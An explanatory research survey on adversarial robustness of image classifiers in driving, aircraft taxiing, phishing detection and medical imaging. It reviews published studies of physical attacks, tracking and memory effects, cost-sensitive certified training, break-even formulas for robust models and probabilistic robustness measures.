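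Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) and its camera takes 20 pictures a second, or one every 0.67 metres. If the car brakes hard, at 6 m/s², it needs 15 metres to stop. A classifier that can recognise the sign from 45 metres away therefore has 30 metres, or about 45 pictures, to do so before the car must brake.

Driving software usually acts on more than one frame. A component called a tracker links detections from successive frames and keeps a list of the objects around the car. The tracker in Baidu Apollo, an industrial driving system, adds an object after 4 detections in a row and removes it after 6 misses in a row, according to *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023). With that tracker, a misread sign leads to a collision only if every condition below holds.

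| Stage | Condition for the error to cause harm |
|---|---|
| Detection | The classifier misses or misreads the sign in many successive frames |
| Tracking | The tracker never receives 4 detections in a row, or loses the sign again after 6 misses in a row |
| Map and other sensors | No map entry or second sensor tells the car to stop |
| Planning | The planner has no other reason to slow down, such as a car waiting ahead |
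| Braking | The error lasts until the car is within 15 metres of the stop line |
| Junction | Someone is in the car's path, and nobody manages to prevent the collision |

If the tracker is already tracking the sign, five misread frames in a row make no difference. Even if the classifier misses the sign from 45 metres away to 18, four detections over the next two metres leave just enough room to stop. At 35 mph, those detections would come too late because the car needs 20 metres to stop. The car can tolerate more errors if the tracker keeps undetected objects for longer. One tracker that Wang and colleagues tried keeps an object through 40 missed frames, during which a car at 30 mph travels 27 metres.

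### Stop signs in a simulated car

Wang and colleagues used a simulation to find out how often published attacks satisfy these conditions up to the stop line. They printed altered stop signs from earlier research, all meant to hide the sign from an object detector, a network that finds and classifies the objects in a picture. They filmed the signs at a roadside from 45 metres down to 4 and recorded how often four detectors found them at each distance. A driving simulator then hid the sign from the car as often as the detectors had missed it, while ordinary tracking, planning and control software drove the car. Each test consisted of ten runs at 25, 30 or 35 mph, and they counted the runs in which the car crossed the stop line. They left out speeds at which the car failed to stop for an unaltered sign.

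Averaged over all distances, the detectors missed the altered signs in 5% to 71% of frames, depending on the detector and the attack. The car stopped in time in every run.

The averages overstate what the attacks achieved. The 71% figure is for YOLOv2, an old detector that could not find an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres either. Its detection rates imply that it missed the unaltered sign in 66% of frames by the same measure, so the attack raised the miss rate by only about 5 percentage points.

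The newer YOLOv5 detects signs from farther away, and its results show why distance matters. The table gives the share of frames in which it detected each sign.

| Distance to the sign | Unaltered sign | Published attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–35 m | 52.3% | 3.9% | 0% |
| 25–30 m | 89.4% | 48.4% | 0.3% |
| 20–25 m | 98.7% | 88.2% | 6.6% |
| 15–20 m | 100% | 99.7% | 52.8% |
| 10–15 m | 100% | 100% | 95.7% |

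At 35 mph, the car has to detect the sign from at least 20 metres away to stop in time. With the published attack, YOLOv5 still detected the sign in 88% of frames between 25 and 20 metres, and the car stopped in all ten runs. Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attack to take the whole vehicle into account. Detection over the same distance fell to 7%, and the car crossed the stop line in all ten runs. At 25 mph, where the car needs only about 10 metres to stop, the same sign never caused a violation.

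The redesigned attack raised YOLOv5's average miss rate from 41% to 62%, but raised the share of runs with violations at 35 mph from 0% to 100%. Across all the detectors and speeds tested, the redesigned attacks caused violations in about 70% of runs. At 35 mph, better detection at 20 to 25 metres would protect this car far more than the same improvement at 10 to 15 metres. A robust accuracy score that pools all distances would count the two improvements equally.

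Wang and colleagues conclude that the earlier attacks have no effect on the whole system, but their later tests include exceptions. When the car braked at a gentler 3.4 m/s², the published attack on YOLOv5 caused violations at 35 mph in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracking settings and in 50% with another system's settings. At that speed and braking rate, the car needs about 36 metres to stop, and YOLOv5 often misses unaltered signs at that distance too. A published T-shirt pattern meant to hide a pedestrian led to collisions in 47% of runs on average, ranging from 7% at 25 mph to 80% at 35 mph. The results don't include rates for an unaltered sign or an ordinary shirt, so it's unclear how many of these failures the attacks caused.

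The simulation let Wang and colleagues count collisions without endangering anyone and change one setting at a time. But the simulator decided at random, independently for each frame, whether to drop the sign, which probably favours the car. On a real road, glare or an awkward angle could hide a sign for many frames in a row. A detector that misses 60% of frames independently has only a 5% chance of missing six given frames in a row, but if its misses come in long blocks, the chance could approach 60%. The filming and the simulated drives also took place in sunshine, so they don't show how altered signs would work in fog or rain. On the other hand, a real car might be safer than the simulated one if it compared the camera's view with a second sensor such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Wang and colleagues suggest this as a partial defence.

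### Sign recognition in cars on sale

Road tests don't require a model of the car, but researchers can run fewer trials and can't let the car hit anyone. In an early example, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving, even though the researchers had no access to its internals. This result shows that such attacks are possible, but because it covers only one product, it doesn't show how many cars are vulnerable.

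Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, from leading brands in the United States. They tried two versions each of three published attacks on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of attack, sign and car. For each combination, they drove past the sign three times and checked whether the dashboard displayed the sign when it should. The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for detectors that the attacks had not been designed for.

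The other two combinations, both against one car's recognition of stop signs, succeeded every time. The original papers had reported success rates of only 19% and 46% for these two attacks on unfamiliar detectors. The third attack, reported at 90%, failed on every car. Success against research models was therefore a poor predictor of which attack would work on a product.

Part of the explanation may be that three of the four cars remember signs by location. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. These three cars still treated the sign as present. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during every period long enough for the car to register it. To make the car see a sign that isn't there, an attack has to work during only one. If an attack succeeds with probability x in each of m such periods,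 and the periods are independent, then

chance of hiding a real sign = x^m

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)^m

With x = 50% and m = 5, an attack hides a real sign 3% of the time and creates a false one 97% of the time. Both attacks would score 50% if their success were averaged over frames. When Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to three published attacks, the success rates for hiding a stop sign fell from 57% to 7%, from 87% to 45% and from 48% to 5%, even on the detectors the attacks were designed for. The attack that scored 45% at hiding a sign scored 88% at creating one. Memory protects a car against missed signs but makes it more vulnerable to false ones, which could cause sudden braking or speeding.

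Memory can't explain all the failed attacks, because the one car without it resisted every attack. The only car that the attacks fooled had memory.

The tests may also make hiding a sign look harder than it is in normal traffic, because Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph for safety. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. By the formula, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each one-second period would succeed about 10% of the time over 22 seconds but 66% over 4. The tests also counted an attack as successful when the symbol was missing from the dashboard, which causes no harm if the driver sees the sign.

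### Guiding an aircraft along a taxiway

Driving tests cover only the situations that testers try. Formal analysis can calculate the probability of failure over every sequence of events in a mathematical model of the system. But *Science of Safe AI* notes that the methods can't handle large networks, and that there is usually no formula for properties that depend on the meaning of an image.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, avoided both obstacles by replacing the camera and the network with a table of error rates. They studied an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, uses each picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within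 8 metres of the line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

They divided the aircraft's position into five classes and its heading into three, then counted TaxiNet's correct and incorrect outputs on 11,108 pictures. When the aircraft was heading right, for example, TaxiNet classified its heading as right 52% of the time, straight 38% and left 11%. They used these frequencies as the probabilities in a Markov chain, a model in which the chances of each next state depend only on the present one. Software then calculated the probability that the aircraft would eventually break one of the two limits.

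Under the published controller rules, the same wrong label can have different consequences. In each row below, the aircraft is heading right, but TaxiNet classifies the heading as "straight" and estimates the position correctly.

| Position of the aircraft | What the controller does | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Left of the line | Turns right | The aircraft turns too far and breaks the heading limit |
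| On the line | Goes straight on | The aircraft drifts to the right of the line |
| Right of the line | Turns left | The aircraft straightens, just as it would after a correct answer |

The harm from a wrong label depends on the aircraft's position as well as on which two classes TaxiNet confused. A single penalty for mistaking "right" for "straight" would therefore be too high in some positions and too low in others.

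Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard, a set of rules that uses activity inside the network to recognise pictures the network is likely to misjudge. When a picture fails the check, the system takes another, and it stops or enters a safe mode after too many failures in a row. About 82% of the pictures passed. On these, TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly 76% of the time, compared with 70% on all the pictures, and the calculated probability of breaking a limit fell. The calculated probability of having to stop was very small, but it was based on the assumption that each new picture has the same 18% chance of failing, even after earlier failures, which gives three failures in a row a probability of 0.6%. A dirty lens or thick fog could cause every picture to fail, so the true probability may be much higher.

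Mangal and colleagues infer from this work that improving a classifier's robustness can directly improve the safety of the whole system. They note that more accurate perception led to stronger safety guarantees in the taxiing study and in a 2022 paper by Calinescu and others. They also cite that paper's finding that networks trained with robustness in mind tend to be more accurate on inputs where they are locally robust, meaning that no small perturbation changes the answer.

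The evidence better supports using local robustness as a guard. If answers that pass a robustness check are more often right, a system that acts only on those answers should make fewer mistakes, provided it can safely wait for another picture. Păsăreanu and colleagues list such a check as an option but didn't use one for TaxiNet. Training a network to be robust on more inputs, by contrast, often lowers clean accuracy, which can weaken the guarantee in this kind of analysis. The net effect depends on which errors the training adds and removes, and repeating the analysis with a new table of error rates could show it.

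A worst-case analysis of the same aircraft is also possible without a norm ball. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) allows TaxiNet's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong and looks for assumptions about the network that would keep the aircraft safe. The analysis therefore focuses on wrong estimates that could take the aircraft past a limit, whatever pixels caused them.

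The probabilities that Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated hold only if the pictures the network sees in use resemble those in the dataset. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) extends the approach by building a separate table of error rates for each environmental condition. Separate tables matter because natural perturbations, such as dim light, persist from one picture to the next. Suppose a network is wrong 5% of the time in bright light and 40% of the time in dim light, half of all journeys take place in each, and three errors in a row cause an accident. Using the average error rate of 22.5%, the chance that the network is wrong on three given pictures in a row is 1.1%. Calculating the chance separately for each condition and then averaging the results gives 3.2%, because the errors cluster on the dim journeys.

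### Attackers' methods in the field

Simulations, road tests and formal models can show what would follow from an attack, but not whether anyone attempts one, for which incident records provide some evidence. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and found no harm from adversarial examples, but their search could find only events that someone had noticed, understood and reported. If a sticker caused a car to run a stop sign, the database might list only a collision. Such databases also leave out most failed attempts, so nobody can use them to calculate how often attacks succeed.

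Phishing leaves better evidence because the pages survive. Apruzzese and colleagues released 100 real phishing pages that a commercial detector had handled poorly, and two researchers tried to infer how each page had evaded it. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reports, among other findings, that 25 pages showed the company's name in a different style and 11 had a stretched logo. Other pages had a blurry logo or an odd background pattern. Stretching a logo, like shifting a photograph by one pixel, can be a large change in any ℓp norm. But only the attackers could confirm that they meant to fool the detector, and some of the stretched logos may be careless work.

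Attackers may still search for small, effective changes even though gradients are absent from the record. Nasr and colleagues point out that an attacker could find adversarial examples by trial and error. The title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* could therefore be accurate even if some attackers use small perturbations. Field data would need to show how large the changes were, as well as how the attackers found them.

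Researchers have also published little about the money and effort that attacks require. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Only three of those gave a cost in money, and none counted the human effort. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is part of a larger system. A realistic estimate for an altered stop sign would include the money and effort needed to get past the tracker, the map and the driver.

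## Cost models: weighting errors by the harm they do

A virus scanner that misses a malicious program can expose a whole company, while one that flags a harmless program wastes a few minutes of someone's time. Uniform worst-case training penalises these mistakes equally, whereas a cost model weights each mistake by the harm it does. Researchers have used these weights to train classifiers that resist the most harmful mistakes, and to work out when a robust classifier is worth its lower accuracy.

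### A cost matrix in the training objective

*Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) uses a cost matrix C to weight errors by harm during certified training. Each entry C(j, k) is the harm done when an attacker gets an input of class j labelled as class k, and is zero if the operator doesn't mind that mistake.

They built on a method by Wong and Kolter that computes a number J(x, k) for each image x and each wrong class k. J is a guaranteed lower bound on the difference between the true class's score and the score for k, anywhere in the ℓ∞ ball around x. If J is positive, no perturbation in the ball can make the network classify the image as k. The bound is conservative because the method computes it over a larger, simpler set that contains all the network's possible outputs.

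Zhang and Evans defined two measures, both computed only on images from classes with at least one costly mistake. With y as the true class,

cost-sensitive robust error = the share of images with J(x, k) < 0 for at least one k where C(y, k) > 0

robust cost = the average, over images, of the sum of C(y, k) over every k with J(x, k) < 0

The second measure overstates the harm a single attack can do. Suppose the cost of reading a digit as a larger one is the square of the difference. If the method cannot rule out any wrong label for an image of 0, the robust cost is the sum of the costs of all nine wrong labels (1, 4, 9 and so on up to 81), which is 285. An attack can produce only one wrong label, so the real loss is at most 81.

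To train the network, they minimised

average of L(f(x), y) + α × Σ over classes j of [ average over x in class j of log(1 + Σ over k of C(j, k) × exp(−J(x, k))) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on unaltered images, and α sets the weight of robustness relative to it. In the second term, a mistake with zero cost adds nothing. If the only costly mistake has a cost of 1, the penalty is 0.13 when J is 2 and 2.13 when J is −2. If the cost is 10, the penalty is 0.86 even when J is 2, so training keeps pushing the true class further ahead of that wrong answer.

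The table compares this method with uniform certified training, at a radius of 0.2 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. It shows the share of relevant images for which the proof failed.

| Dataset | Mistake that counts | Uniform training | Cost-sensitive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 read as 9 | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| MNIST | 8 read as any other digit | 22.3% | 5.8% |
| MNIST | Any other digit read as 1 | 2.2% | 0.1% |
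| MNIST | Any odd digit misread | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Frog labelled "bird" | 19.9% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dog labelled as anything else | 57.2% | 28.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Animal labelled as a vehicle | 16.7% | 7.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vehicle labelled as an animal | 12.1% | 8.0% |

The gains were generally largest when the cost matrix included few mistakes. When it included half of all possible mistakes, as for the odd digits, the error fell by less than a third. The network has limited capacity, and the method saves it by not defending against mistakes outside the matrix, so choosing which mistakes to include also means choosing which attacks to leave open.

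On MNIST, clean accuracy hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, clean error fell from 31.8% to between 24.8% and 31.6%, depending on the task. Part of this improvement may not come from the cost weighting, because only the new method had a separate term for unaltered images. Even with a perturbation radius one-fourth the usual size, the best of these networks misclassified about 25% of unaltered images.

Another MNIST experiment separated the effect of costs from that of robustness. Misreading a digit as a larger one again had a cost equal to the square of the difference, and misreading it as a smaller one had a cost of 0.1.

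| Training | Clean error | Average cost without attack | Robust cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9% | 0.054 | 85.2 |
| Cost-sensitive only | 2.6% | 0.016 | 85.2 |
| Uniformly robust | 3.5% | 0.252 | 2.0 |
| Cost-sensitive and robust | 3.4% | 0.060 | 0.9 |

Weighting by cost without robust training gave no certified protection. Uniform robust training gave a great deal of protection, but it made errors on unattacked digits almost five times as costly as the ordinary network's. Adding the cost matrix to robust training removed nearly all of that increase and also halved the robust cost. The two robust networks had almost the same clean error, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference in cost.

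### Certificates for the costly mistakes only

Wong and Kolter's method is practical only for small networks. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, applied the same idea to randomized smoothing, which works for large ones. In the formula for the certified radius, they replaced the runner-up class with the most common *costly* answer:

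r = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p_c))

Here p₁ is the share of the leading class, which must be the true class, and p_c is the largest share among the classes that carry a cost when confused with it.

Suppose a classifier labels 65% of the noisy copies of a skin image as one type of malignant tumour, 30% as another malignant type and 3% as benign. With σ = 0.5, the usual certified radius is 0.23, because a small change to the image might turn one malignant label into the other. If only the label "benign" counts as harmful, the radius is 0.57 for the same network and image. The radius is larger because the certificate no longer covers confusion between the two malignant types, which the operator has declared harmless.

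Xin and colleagues also trained networks to enlarge this radius, giving more weight to more harmful mistakes. On CIFAR-10, with one class declared sensitive, they certified 54.8% of that class's images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with 27.3% for the best method that treated all mistakes equally. Their networks' overall accuracy was 67.5%, slightly above that of the other methods. But giving the sensitive class more weight in ordinary noise training raised the certified share from 22.3% to 50.6%, so most of the gain did not need the new training method. The new method had a clearer lead when only one particular misclassification counted, at 92.4% against 80.4% for the best reweighted method.

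They compared their method with Zhang and Evans's on a single costly confusion, at a smaller noise level. The certified shares were similar, at 93.5% and 92.4%, but overall accuracy was 80.9% for the newer method and 61.2% for the older one.

Their most realistic test used HAM10k, a collection of photographs of pigmented skin lesions. They weighted calling a malignant lesion benign ten times as heavily as the reverse error.

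| Method | Accuracy | Malignant lesions found | Share of "malignant" labels that were right | Certified share of sensitive images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best method without costs | 82.7% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 21.1% |
| Xin and colleagues' method | 83.2% | 41.3% | 52.0% | 34.4% |

This is a real improvement at almost the same accuracy, but the better classifier still missed nearly six in ten malignant lesions, even without an attack. The figures imply that about 17% of the lesions were malignant. Among 1,000 lesions, the classifier would then miss about 102 malignant ones and raise 66 false alarms. If a miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm, as the study assumes, these errors would cost about 1,080 in total, compared with about 830 for calling every lesion malignant.

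No clinic would want that policy, so perhaps the ratio omits some of the harm of false alarms. The classifier also picks the most likely class, regardless of how much harm each error does. With a 10-to-1 ratio and reliable probabilities, the rule with less expected harm is to answer "malignant" whenever the probability of malignancy exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%.

### Attacks on the expected cost

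Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, tested this kind of rule under attack. For each possible answer a, the classifier computes

expected cost of a = Σ over classes b of (cost of answering a when the truth is b) × (probability of b)

and gives the answer with the lowest expected cost. This needs no retraining, so they could apply it to ImageNet networks that other researchers had already trained adversarially. They declared 100 of the 1,000 classes sensitive, at random. Labelling a sensitive image as insensitive cost 200, the reverse cost 5, and confusions within a group cost 1 or 2.

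They also designed a matching attack. The standard attack raises the probability of a chosen wrong class, while theirs looks for the perturbation that makes the lowest cost of any answer as high as possible. This pushes the network towards maximum uncertainty about which answer is safe. Both attacks had an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255.

| Input | Accuracy, most likely class | Average cost, most likely class | Accuracy, cheapest answer | Average cost, cheapest answer |
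|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 68.3% | 6.47 | 61.2% | 2.38 |
| Attack towards a random class | 57.0% | 8.44 | 41.4% | 2.94 |
| Attack on expected cost | 60.1% | 13.94 | 49.2% | 3.50 |

The attack that targeted expected cost caused fewer errors than the standard attack but did more harm. It would have ranked as the weaker of the two by robust accuracy.

Hartnett and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks remain vulnerable to attacks that raise the expected cost. Even with the rule of choosing the lowest-cost answer, the attack raised the average cost by nearly half. The rule still helped a great deal, since its average cost under attack was 3.50, about half the usual rule's average cost with no attack. These figures probably understate what an attacker could do, because the attacks took only ten steps, and attacks with 100 or 200 steps were considerably stronger.

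All three studies weight the outcome of an attack but leave the set of permitted perturbations unchanged. Zhang and Evans acknowledge the weaknesses of ℓp distance, and Hartnett and colleagues treat the choice of set as a separate question. The quadratic costs in the MNIST experiments are based on a cheque forger who wants a bank's software to read a larger sum. The cost matrix fits this aim well, but the ℓp ball allows only faint changes to the digits, while a forger with a pen can add a stroke. A cost matrix also assigns a single value to each confusion, which would not suit the taxiing aircraft.

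### When robustness repays its accuracy loss

A cost model can also help an operator decide whether to use a robust classifier at all. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary classifier of accuracy A with a robust one of accuracy A − z. A share p of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs c_n and an error caused by an attack costs c_a. They assume that every attack on the ordinary classifier succeeds, and that the robust classifier errs on attacks only as often as on other inputs. The average cost per prediction is then

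ordinary classifier: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p

robust classifier: (1 − A + z) × [c_n(1 − p) + c_a p]

The robust classifier makes z more errors per ordinary input, which costs an extra c_n(1 − p)z. In return it stops a share A − z of the attacks, which saves c_a p(A − z). Setting the two equal gives the largest accuracy loss worth accepting:

z = c_a p A / (c_n(1 − p) + c_a p)

If both kinds of error do equal harm, this reduces to z = pA. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust classifier may lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. The table gives the limit for other cases, again with A = 95%.

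| Share of inputs that are attacks | Equal costs | Attack errors 10 times as costly | Attack errors 100 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 points | 0.9 points | 8.6 points |
| 1% | 0.95 points | 8.7 points | 47.7 points |
| 10% | 9.5 points | 50.0 points | 87.2 points |

Raff and colleagues recommend against robust models for most companies. The first column supports that recommendation, but the last column supports using robust models even when attacks are rare. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, as when a fraudulent borrower moves the money to a country that won't return it.

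The assumption about the robust classifier is generous, because real ones err far more often under attack. If G is the number of points by which the robust classifier beats the ordinary one under attack, the break-even becomes

p / (1 − p) = (c_n × z) / (c_a × G)

The CIFAR-10 network that Tsipras and colleagues trained in 2018 lost 12.6 points of accuracy on clean inputs and gained 41.9 points under attack. If errors on clean and attacked inputs did equal harm, this trade would be worthwhile only if attacks made up more than 23% of inputs. For the 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues, which lost about 6 points and gained about 74, the threshold is 7.5%. It would fall to 0.08% if errors under attack did 100 times as much harm. Better training methods have therefore made robustness worthwhile at a much lower rate of attack, as long as the attacks stay within the perturbation ball.

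Gilmer and colleagues reproduced a plot of the same kind from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). Kannan and colleagues trained ImageNet networks to give similar scores to an image and its attacked version. Their defence reached 27.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network and 3.9% for a version of standard adversarial training. The plot shows each network's accuracy as the share of attacked inputs rises from none to all. The new defence overtakes the ordinary network when attacks make up 7.1% of inputs, which implies that it loses about 2 percentage points of accuracy on clean images. Standard adversarial training is not the most accurate at any share, although it beats the ordinary network when every input is attacked and the new defence when none is.

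The 7.1% figure depended on the measured gain, which shrank under a stronger attack. In the same month that Gilmer and colleagues published the figure, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked the released network with up to 1,000 steps, where the original tests had used at most ten, and its accuracy fell to 0.6% (*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, 2018). If the ordinary network scored zero, a gain of 0.6 points for a loss of 2 would be worthwhile only if attacks made up more than three quarters of all inputs. Kannan and colleagues replied that their results came from different networks, which they had not released. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) found that the defence may give some robustness, but much less than they had claimed. An operator who relies on a break-even calculation should treat the measured robust accuracy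 as an upper limit and the resulting threshold for p as a lower limit.

Training a robust network also costs more. Let D be the extra training cost divided by the number of predictions the network will make before its next training. The robust classifier pays if

c_a p A − z × [c_n(1 − p) + c_a p] > D

With equal costs c, this becomes c > D / (pA − z), provided pA is larger than z. Raff and colleagues state the same result, but the equation they print before it has a minus sign that should be a plus. They also write that robustness helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, but the formula implies the opposite, because the acceptable loss grows with A.

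Suppose A is 95%, p is 1%, z is half a point and each error costs $1. The robust classifier then saves 0.45 cents per prediction. If ordinary training costs $10,000 and robust training costs ten times as much, the company needs 20 million predictions to recover the extra $90,000. If robust training costs 100 times as much, the low end of Raff and colleagues' estimate, it needs 220 million. A busy service might reach either number quickly. But if z is above 0.95 points, the company never recovers the extra training cost, because the lost accuracy costs more per prediction than the robustness saves.

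### What robust training would have done in eight cases

Raff and colleagues' eight case studies show how often robust training would have addressed the actual problem. Two of them, a copied translation service and Bing's alleged copying of Google's search results, involved no wrong label. Two more are the patterned hat and the attack on Cylance, and only the Cylance attack called for robust learning. The other four are below.

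| Attack | Remedy that Raff and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|
| Fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face check, and obtained $77 million with false invoices | Register people in person and give each a cryptographic key |
| A third party copied Proofpoint's spam filter, using data that the product left in emails, and used the copy to find messages that passed | None in particular, since other parts of the product still worked |
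| Researchers fooled a voice-recognition login with a sound played while the impostor spoke | Accept only registered devices, such as a known phone number |
| A badly configured web service exposed a face-recognition company's code and training data | Keep the original data offline, and make robust learning part of the defence |

The tax fraud has by far the largest stated loss, but norm-ball training would probably have given a gain G close to zero, because a deepfake is a new picture of a face, well outside any small ball around an old one. In that case, no loss of accuracy is worth accepting, however large c_a is. The leaked data, by contrast, would have let anyone who found it build attacks with full knowledge of the system, though a correctly configured server would have prevented the problem more cheaply.

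Many of these remedies work by lowering p. A service can require a credit card before it accepts queries, or retrain its model every quarter so that old attacks stop working. Raff and colleagues also recommend that companies estimate an upper bound on p by checking a random sample of predictions by hand. If the checkers find no attacks among 3,000 predictions, they can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 0.1% of inputs. This method measures only past attacks that a checker can recognise.

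### Attackers who respond to the defence

The most serious objection to these calculations is that they treat p as fixed. Attackers choose whether to attack, and there may be few attacks because the defence is good.

Suppose a company uses a robust classifier with 92% accuracy, an ordinary one would have 95%, and errors caused by attacks cost ten times as much as ordinary errors. The company finds that only 0.05% of inputs are attacks. At that rate, the formula justifies giving up only about half a percentage point of accuracy for robustness, so the company switches to the ordinary classifier. It expects its costs per 1,000 predictions to fall from 80 to 55 times the cost of an ordinary error. But once attackers learn that their methods work again, attacks rise to 1% of inputs and the total rises to 150. The company's estimate was too low because it used the attack rate for the robust classifier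 instead of the rate the ordinary one would face.

Attackers can also respond by changing their method, which has the opposite effect. If a share s of them can switch to something outside the ball, such as a cropped video or a rewritten email, the robust classifier stops only the rest. The acceptable loss becomes

z = c_a p(1 − s)A / (c_n(1 − p) + c_a p(1 − s))

When attacks made up 0.1% of inputs and were 100 times as harmful, the limit was 8.6 points. If nine in ten attackers can switch to attacks outside the perturbation ball, it falls to 0.9. So the objection favours robustness only where the ball covers most of what attackers could do, and counts against it where they have easy alternatives.

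Gilmer and colleagues also point out that a defender who sees the attack before choosing a defense has a large advantage, because the defender can collect and train on the inputs that any fixed method of attack produces. The owner of a spam filter can fail to stop the first attack, retrain the filter and recover. An operator who can't tolerate even one failure has to prepare for attacks that nobody has tried yet, and past values of p are little help in predicting those.

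Game theory can account for such responses. Hartnett and colleagues listed the average cost of each pairing of four ways of answering with six attacks, then looked for a pair in which neither side would gain by switching alone. In that pair, the defender gives the answer with the lowest expected cost, the attacker targets expected cost, and both first correct the network's probabilities to match how often it is right. The average cost is 3.39, or 4.16 if the defender skips the correction. The game assumes that an attack takes place. A version for operators would also let the attacker choose not to attack, but this requires knowing what an attack costs the attacker, which researchers have seldom measured.

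Raff and colleagues accept that the answer will change over time. As a company improves its other security, attacking the classifier will eventually become the easiest way in, so they want every company to include robustness in its long-term plan. They consider it already urgent for governments, banks and suppliers whose models other companies build into their products.

### Setting the costs

Hartnett and colleagues raise the other main difficulty, which is that missing a malignant tumour is clearly worse than a false alarm, but it is hard to say whether it is 10, 100 or 1,000 times worse. If the classifier chooses the answer with the least expected harm, it calls a lesion malignant once the probability of malignancy reaches about 9% at a ratio of 10, or 0.1% at a ratio of 1,000. The break-even point also depends heavily on this ratio. If attacks make up 0.1% of inputs and A is 95%, the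 acceptable loss is 0.9 points at a ratio of 10 and 47.5 points at a ratio of 1,000.

An operator often doesn't need an exact ratio, though. Suppose the robust classifier loses 6 points. With the same A and p, it is worth using if an attack error does more than about 67 times as much harm as an ordinary one. A bank may not know whether a successful fraud costs it 200 or 2,000 times as much as a mistaken refusal, but either figure favors the robust classifier. If the estimates fall on both sides of 67, the calculation at least shows that the decision depends on the ratio.

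Uniform robust training still assigns weights to errors, even if developers don't choose them, because it treats all mistakes as equal. Equal weights are certainly wrong for many uses. Gilmer and colleagues note that designers of spam filters already treat losing an important email as worse than letting a spam message through.

It is harder to decide whose costs to count. Zhang and Evans define cost as potential harm to whoever deploys the model, and Raff and colleagues count losses to the company. For a spam filter, the deployer's losses may be close to the total harm. When a car fails to detect a pedestrian, most of the harm falls on the pedestrian, and the manufacturer bears only the part that courts and regulators pass on to it. A company could therefore apply the break-even formula correctly and still choose a classifier that is too dangerous for other people.

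## Statistical measures: weighting perturbations by how often they occur

The cost models weight errors by harm, but they still judge a robust classifier by the worst perturbation in the ball, however unlikely it is. Probabilistic robustness weights the perturbations as well. It is the probability that the answer stays correct when the perturbation comes at random from a stated distribution:

PR(x) = the probability, for δ drawn from D(x), that f(x + δ) = y

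D(x) is the distribution of perturbations around input x, such as the noise a particular camera adds, and y is the true label. Averaging PR(x) over the test inputs gives a score for the whole classifier.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed a measure of this kind because some risk is acceptable in most applications. A manufacturer deciding whether to sell a car needs to know how often its network fails, which a proof that it can fail doesn't establish. Their measure counts how often the network's answer changes, so a network that always gives the same wrong answer gets a perfect score. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, fixed this by comparing the answer with the true label, as in the formula above.

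### Robust on half the images or nearly robust on all

Suppose two classifiers both label the same 100 unperturbed images correctly. Classifier A makes no error anywhere in the ball around each of 50 images, but errs on 20% of random perturbations of the other 50. Classifier B errs on 1% of random perturbations of every image.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 50% | 0% |
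| Probabilistic robustness | 90% | 99% |

If a camera adds this noise to a million images, A gets about 100,000 wrong and B about 10,000. An attacker who can search the ball succeeds on half of A's images and all of B's.

A's errors also cluster, which matters for systems that act on several pictures in a row. If the noise changes from one picture to the next but the scene stays the same, the chance of three errors in a row is 0.4% for A and one in a million for B.

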